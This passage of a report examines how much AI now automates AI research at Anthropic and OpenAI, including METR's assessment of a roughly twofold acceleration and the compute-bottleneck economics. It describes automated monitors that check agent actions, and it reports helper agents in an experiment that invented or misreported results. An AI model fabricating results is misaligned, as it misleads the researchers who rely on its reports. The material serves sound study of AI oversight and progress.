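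For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in an October 2025 blog post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code. Models have improved a lot since then, but newer figures have the same problem. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

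Claude now writes better code as well as more of it. Many, but not all, of Anthropic's staff think its code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended engineering tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. Another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded. If that model was lenient, both numbers are too high, but leniency alone wouldn't explain such a large rise.

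Reviewing code is less automated than writing it. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past expert engineers and caused incidents on its website, claude.ai.

### Experiments with a score to improve

Claude does best when someone has already set the goal and the measure of success. In the speed test that Clark cites, Claude repeatedly rewrites the training code, runs it and times it. The faster code must pass the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

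Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the original code was. Comparing models with each other on the same code, or with a skilled person, is more informative. But Anthropic's human benchmark covers at most a day's work, so it doesn't establish how far an expert could get in a month.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, the Claude-based agents that designed their own experiments in April 2026, worked on a harder problem, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was how well the weak model did alone, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The agents aimed to bring the strong model as close to the ceiling as possible with only the weak model as its teacher. If the floor were 60 per cent and the ceiling 80,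 a method that brought the strong model to 70 would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. With the floor and ceiling in the example, the researchers would have reached 64.6 per cent and the agents 79.4 per cent.

This is the best evidence that AI systems can carry out a whole research project. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and chose what to try next. But they worked for about ten times as many hours as the two people, assuming a 40-hour week, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases. People had also already turned a vague question into one with a floor and a ceiling for the agents, which is much of the difficulty of research.

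### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher's next step sent the session off course for a while. It then gave several Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's.

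Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so even an ordinary suggestion could win. The results therefore don't show that Claude now makes better research decisions than Anthropic's staff. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

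An overall comparison depends on how often each kind of decision occurs. If a tenth of the researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, a model that won 64 per cent of the time on detours and 20 per cent on strong moves would beat the researcher about 24 per cent of the time. It would win half the time only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours.

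The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more meaningful, since both models were tested on the same 129 moments. But with so few, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and a Claude judge might favour suggestions that resemble its own. The test also covers only steps within an investigation that the researcher had already chosen.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Tests of coding and judgment, even together, don't measure the whole research process. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype measure of the whole process, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other records of its work, then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

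| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None |

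In February the share at AL4 had been below 1 per cent. The fast rise since then could exaggerate the underlying change, because the index measures how much work has reached a given level. If a lot of work was just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised all of it to that level by August. The figure also isn't weighted by how much each task matters to the next model, so 26 per cent of the work could account for much more or much less than 26 per cent of the progress.

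Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Until they have one, the index will be more useful for tracking Anthropic over time than for comparing it with rivals.

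People can supervise at AL4 without watching every step. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Staff can still inspect the work they have delegated, but at this scale software does most of the routine checking.

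### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified research, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

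The intern still needs a good deal of help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how agents did on tasks that its researchers gave them. Over a recent six-month period, agents completed fewer than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours without human intervention. The share of all such tasks that they completed alone must be lower still, because this figure leaves out failures. OpenAI also finds that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, and these tasks are shorter than the ones that take a few days. This is consistent with the company's claim, because its definition allows for human direction, but researchers can't simply assign a task and return when it is done.

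By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, they had worked less than the staff did. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company had far more computing power by then.

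OpenAI set thresholds for AI self-improvement in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" requires fully automated AI research. A model could reach High without coming close to a closed loop, because an assistant works on problems that someone else has chosen.

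### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions that came with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then graded the result as a conference reviewer would. This method, which they call *shadow evaluation*, is hard to cheat because the answer isn't online or in the model's training data, and the grader has spent months on the same question.

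One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike the kind it is meant to handle. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credits for running the model, further credits for experiments, and full web access. It could delegate work to other agents and have AI tools review its drafts.

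The agents handled the engineering very well. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments. The researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who responded had predicted that agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

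Even so, both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 1 is a strong rejection. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but problems began when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after about five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small experiments with artificial data. It then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could work, although it had more than 100 hours left. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

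The agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents left more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which the agents had known about from the start.

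Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented evidence to make their papers look better. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time.

Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding tool, to check whether the first agent's failure was due to the model or its software. GPT-5.6 Sol found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial ones. But it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Like the first agent, it made no novel contribution.

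Two cases can't establish how often agents fail. If agents had a 30 per cent chance of producing an acceptable paper, the median guess among the collaborators, two attempts would both fail about half the time. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The original authors had spent much longer on their research, and no human team attempted the questions in six days. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

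The logs are better evidence than the scores because they record how the agents failed, and the same failures occurred with a different model and different software. More money probably wouldn't have helped the first two agents, which didn't spend their full budgets, but better models might. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in AI research the company had deliberately limited. They plan to repeat the work with newer models.

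Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. A paper by AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana, passed review for a workshop in 2025. Another, by Intology's system Zochi, was accepted at a major language-processing conference, though humans gave some help in preparing it. But acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

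### The steps that still need people

OpenAI sorts its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which is divided into six phases. This section uses the same phases to describe how far automation has gone.

| Phase | What AI systems do now | Extent of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to pursue | Suggest next steps, sometimes good ones | Mostly human |
| Design ideas and experiments | Design whole projects if people supply the problem and the score; struggle to rethink an open-ended project that is failing | Assisted |
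| Build code and data | Write most of the code, while people direct and review it | Largely automated |
| Run experiments and training jobs | Launch and watch jobs, and repair most failures | Largely automated, under supervision |
| Analyse results | Measure and compare well, but can draw broad conclusions from weak tests | Assisted |
| Communicate findings | Write full drafts, which experts may find hard to follow | Assisted |

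OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning also makes up only a tiny fraction of the text that its agents produce, but this is weak evidence that people do most of the planning, since a decision to cancel a project takes fewer words than the code for it.

The phases in the middle of the table could change fairly soon. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. The reviewers rejected both bad papers in the experiment, but it included no good papers, so they might simply reject everything.

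Kirgis and colleagues also admit they don't know how much frontier research depends on open-ended questions. If most of that research consists of improving known scores, today's agents could do a larger share of the important work than the two rejections suggest. Company claims about such work can be hard to check. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but this doesn't appear in the 81-page document it published about the system.

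METR has seen more of the evidence than most outsiders. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Globaia's summary of METR's wider assessment, AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers describe "signs of life". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge how strong those signs are.

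## How much AI has sped up AI progress so far

Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and AI is probably the main reason. METR reached both judgments after examining the company's internal data for eleven weeks, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The estimate of the pace is based on benchmark scores, but the attribution to AI is closer to an informed guess. Judging by the available numbers, the feedback loop probably couldn't sustain itself yet, even at the doubled pace.

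### Faster tasks, more productive researchers, faster progress

People often conflate three measures of how much AI speeds up AI progress. The first is how much faster AI makes a single task, such as fixing a bug. The second is how much more a researcher produces in a month, which includes all the work AI doesn't help with. The third is how much faster models gain capability, which also depends on chips and on how hard the next improvement is to find.

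Speeding up one task a lot may speed up overall progress only a little. If AI makes coding ten times faster, and coding takes up half of each researcher's time, output per researcher rises only 1.8-fold, by Amdahl's law. Suppose staff account for a third of the laboratory's research effort, in line with an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the supply of chips for experiments doesn't change, total research effort then rises by about 22 per cent. Algorithms supply only about half of all progress, so even if they improve 22 per cent faster, models improve only about 11 per cent faster.

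The loss would be smaller if AI also helped researchers learn more from each experiment, and larger if the extra work had little value. Either way, a figure for one of the three quantities can't be used as an estimate of another.

### Trials and self-reports

The best-controlled evidence about individual workers is also some of the oldest. In a trial published in 2025, METR studied 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI.

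The developers had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. In IBM's Japanese-language article *Does AI Really Make Coding Faster?*, METR's Nate Rush said the team couldn't yet explain this gap. He added that time saved is only one aspect of productivity.

The slowdown is out of date because coding agents have improved enormously, but the developers' overestimate of their own speed, by a factor of about 1.4, is still relevant. If Anthropic's staff made the same error in March 2026, their reported uplift of four would have been just under three. Nobody knows whether the error grows or shrinks as the tools get better.

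Later figures are self-reported. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported productivity gains ranging from 1.4-fold to 2-fold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by the autumn, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR took the 12-fold figure from informal Slack polls and interviews.

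People asked how much AI speeds up their work have to imagine doing the same work without it, including much that they would never have attempted. A researcher who used to run one analysis a week and now runs twelve may honestly report a twelvefold gain. But if she would have run the most useful analysis anyway, the other eleven together might add only half as much value as that one, and her useful output would have risen 1.5-fold.

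Survey results also depend on how a company asks the questions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the case Anthropic made in its February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

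The trend in self-reports is more informative than their level if their bias stays roughly constant. Cunningham and colleagues find the magnitudes hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. A twelvefold gain in personal productivity is also consistent with a twofold gain in the pace of progress. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them 12 times as productive raises total effort only about 2.3-fold.

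### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment avoids many of these problems by starting from the models instead of the workers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

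The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see at Anthropic, including historical data on algorithmic efficiency, records attributing progress to particular employees, spending on AI agents over time and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. Anthropic also made available the two researchers who, METR believes, know most about measuring the acceleration there. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

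METR saw the unreleased models' scores. Three of these models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Their scores matter because Anthropic's staff were already working with models that the public had never seen.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

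The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. When METR tried other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean that progress had hardly accelerated, to 2.9.

Including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so comparing them could hide some of Anthropic's progress. Which explanation is right matters because 1.4 is below the bottom of the main confidence interval.

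Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project reached this estimate after seeing the internal evidence. They had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power meant that other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. METR acknowledges that the team didn't fully agree, in a text that uncutnews.ch's *AI Development Is Advancing Ever Faster* reproduces in German.

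The same text gives reasons why the estimate could be too low or too high. METR may have underestimated the acceleration if growth has risen further in recent months, or if AECI misses some of the models' practical usefulness. It may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, since an ordinary pace would then look fast by comparison. AECI also concentrates on tasks with answers that a program or grader can check. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with the best models already scoring close to the maximum, so further gains are hard to measure.

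METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If so, software progress must have accelerated by more than overall progress did. For example, if training compute supplied half of the earlier progress and has kept its old pace, software progress must be 2.8 times as fast for the total to be 1.9 times as fast.

That is close to the 3.3-fold increase that Davidson guessed for a fully automated laboratory after its initial burst, yet Anthropic's research is far from fully automated. METR found that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people, not by making major contributions of its own. Davidson's guess may be too low, or AECI may overstate the acceleration. Anthropic may also be going through a temporary burst, because its use of AI agents is growing much faster than it can sustain.

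METR also looked for anything that would stop progress within the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or further algorithmic improvements. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck and concluded that further acceleration is a serious risk. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it has little confidence in that part of the assessment.

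### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the missing material in general terms. It accepts that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

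Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report in the coming weeks analysing Anthropic's pace and where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

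The redactions don't imply that the hidden evidence is weaker than METR says. METR had reasons to be careful, and it disclosed some uncomfortable facts about the process. During the assessment, for example, a member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis, though they can judge how careful it was.

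METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the speed-up from AI, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public report described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

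The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. It matters only because the public version used 2 as a cutoff and placed Anthropic below it. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but wasn't speaking for the team, reads the new findings as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy.

### The share due to AI

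METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but says this is substantially uncertain. Measuring the share directly would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have progressed with the same people and chips but no AI assistance.

The evidence for the guess is indirect. METR's interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but they have all the weaknesses of self-reports. METR is confident that training compute does not explain the faster pace, but that leaves more staff, more chips for experiments, better data and new training methods as possible causes. METR saw staff numbers and internal measures of efficiency that could help to separate these causes, yet its 80 per cent is still a judgment about how to weigh them, not a calculation that others can check.

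The figure also refers only to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI's extra help would be about 1.18, so that help makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. The speed-up falls to about 1.3 times if AI accounts for only half of that increase, or for 80 per cent of an increase from 1 to 1.4. These calculations leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

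The timing also makes the acceleration harder to interpret. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part when the faster growth began in late 2025, and that AI then became the main cause while the pace stayed high. That is plausible, because Anthropic's use of agents grew rapidly during 2026. But it means that the acceleration didn't simply follow the arrival of better research agents.

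An earlier acceleration is a good reason for caution. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, almost exactly the size of the change METR reports. Growth in METR's time-horizon measure sped up by 40 per cent that October. Coding agents couldn't have been responsible, since Anthropic released the preview of Claude Code only in February 2025. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

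So a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress without AI doing much of the research. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one. But the public evidence can't rule out that another change of method contributed to the new acceleration.

### Released models and internal models

Judging by released models alone, one can still doubt that progress has accelerated again. Thezvi, who expects dangerous self-improvement soon, accepts that it was defensible to see only a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview in an otherwise unchanged trend. A one-time jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress look similar at first, and we can tell them apart only by looking at later models.

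METR had those later models, and including the recent internal ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card (the document that accompanies a model's release), to about 1.9. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Anthropic's acceleration was a single step, but they don't establish whether the rest of the industry has accelerated.

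In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at no less than 1.5-fold, according to thezvi. Because this is a lower bound, it is compatible with the estimate of 1.9. Both figures are higher than expectations from earlier in the year. Thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold in 2026.

An industry-wide trend can also mislead, because total growth speeds up when faster-growing companies make up more of the total. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's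 share of it rose, without either company having to speed up.

Capability scores could behave the same way. If a developer whose models were improving quickly overtook one whose models were improving slowly, the industry's best score would start to rise faster even though both had kept a steady pace. METR avoids this problem by comparing Anthropic only with its own past. But this comparison doesn't show whether a company is advancing the frontier faster or started behind and has been catching up. For that reason, the estimate of 1.4 deserves more attention than most headlines gave it.

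Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index that Epoch AI built from mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models seemed to have driven the acceleration.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads. He projected that Claude would lead most of it by mid-2027, and plausibly nearly all of it by the end of that year. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on the strength of the feedback loop.

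### Nine per cent against fifteen

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made what they call a very rough calibration of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They combined estimates of two of the condition's three factors to work out how large the third would have to be.

They set the return to research, r, to 1. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year, and that research effort was too, because staff and chips had both been growing at about that rate. They estimated how capability responds to efficiency from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, which implies that 1 per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

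With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if this capability gain of 0.065 points raises research effort by at least 1 per cent. At that rate, a full point has to raise it by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from the older model to the newer one would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. The scores differ by 16 points. They assumed that AI gave no uplift at the start of this period, since the evidence at the time was mixed, and a fourfold uplift at the end, as Anthropic's staff had reported. The gain per point is then

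ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The loop therefore had a little over half the strength it needed.

They consider the fourfold uplift very likely too high, which makes 9 per cent generous. The figure is also generous because it treats a gain in staff productivity as a gain in total research effort. However, it is an average over more than a year, and they think each point has been adding more to research as models improve.

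The table shows how the comparison changes with other inputs. The top row comes from Cunningham and colleagues, and the other rows are illustrative calculations using their formula. The 20-point gap is an assumption because the model behind the twelvefold reports has no public score.

| Inputs | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift over 16 points | 9% | 15% |
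| Twofold uplift, the top of METR's survey range, over 16 points | 4% | 15% |
| Fourfold uplift over 16 points, with staff a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| Twelvefold uplift over 20 points | 12% | 15% |
| Twelvefold uplift over 20 points, with staff a third of research effort | 4% | 15% |
| Fourfold uplift over 16 points, with efficiency growing tenfold a year | 9% | 7% |
| Fourfold uplift over 16 points, with research effort growing tenfold a year | 9% | 32% |

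Even the twelvefold self-reports don't reach the threshold when spread over 20 points. If staff count for only a third of research effort, the loop falls short by a factor of about four to five. The same calculation with METR's survey gives a gap of more than tenfold. Ramez Naam's estimate that the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger is therefore within the range these inputs allow. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the loop much closer to the threshold.

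The conclusion reverses if algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite one such estimate, which covers the whole development process and not only pretraining. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to a gain of 7 per cent per point. But research effort may also have been growing faster. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding inference suggests it has, at least recently. If efficiency and effort both grew tenfold a year, r would return to 1 and the threshold to 15 per cent.

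Recent gains could also be much larger than the average. Staff uplift at Anthropic reportedly doubled, from about 6 to about 12, between Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model in the autumn. Taken literally, this doubling meets the 15 per cent threshold if the two models are less than about 4.5 points apart. If staff are a third of research effort, the models would have to be less than 1.5 points apart. Only Anthropic knows the gap, so only it could do this calculation properly today, although the result would still rely on informal polls.

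METR's finding can't replace it, because the condition is about fixed outside inputs and Anthropic's were still growing.

Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial that measures how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model. A laboratory could give some research teams its newest model, leave others with the previous one and compare how much each group achieved over several months. As better models came out during the trial, the laboratory would have to withhold them from some of its own researchers, which could slow their work.

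## Whether computing power limits automated research

In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that laboratories have been adding chips about as fast as staff. But an automated laboratory could add researchers much faster than chips. Each new idea has to be tested, usually by training a model, and AI researchers can't create the chips this requires just by thinking. If experiments became scarce, extra researchers would contribute less and less, and the feedback loop would weaken however good the models were.

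How severely a shortage of computing power limits automated research depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. A researcher with plenty of time might learn as much from ten well-planned training runs as a hurried researcher learns from a hundred.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine experimental compute K and research labour L into research effort F:

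F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal and K, L and F all start at 1. AI then raises research labour a hundredfold while the laboratory gets no new chips. With σ at 2, the exponents inside the brackets are one half, so research effort rises to (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30 times its old level. With σ at 0.5, those exponents are −1, and research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98 times its old level.

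| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Highest possible effort, however much labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu work out what a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would need for explosive growth. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and the return to research, r, has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth could be explosive only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that even a fixed team of people would have kept accelerating. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

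A large burst of progress is still possible with a σ below 1. At 0.9, research effort could grow several hundredfold before reaching the ceiling, though at 0.5 it could barely double.

### Two answers from the same purchases

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how laboratories responded as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If chips can easily replace people, laboratories should have shifted strongly towards chips. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each laboratory chose the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research it wanted to do.

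The first version of the model measures compute in arithmetic operations and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes research compute and labour strong substitutes. When wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, laboratories used about 2.6 per cent more research compute per employee.

The second version instead counts how many trial runs of nearly frontier size a laboratory had enough compute to run, since each run needs more compute as frontier models grow. It gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

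The answers differ because compute got cheaper while frontier-size experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while frontier models come to need a hundred times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs ten times what it did. A laboratory that moves money from salaries to chips is then buying more of something that has become cheaper, if we count operations, but spending more on something that has become more expensive, if we count experiments. People spend more on something as its price rises when they can't manage without it.

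Neither estimate is solid. Laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This keeps the number of frontier-size experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate assumes that operations are the right measure, but in that case including the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. Calculating compute prices another way also lowers the first estimate to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, while the second stays near or below zero in every check.

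The data also come from years when people did almost all the research, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if research labour suddenly rose a hundredfold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the results inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. If doubling the researchers alone achieved nearly as much as doubling both, compute would not yet be the constraint.

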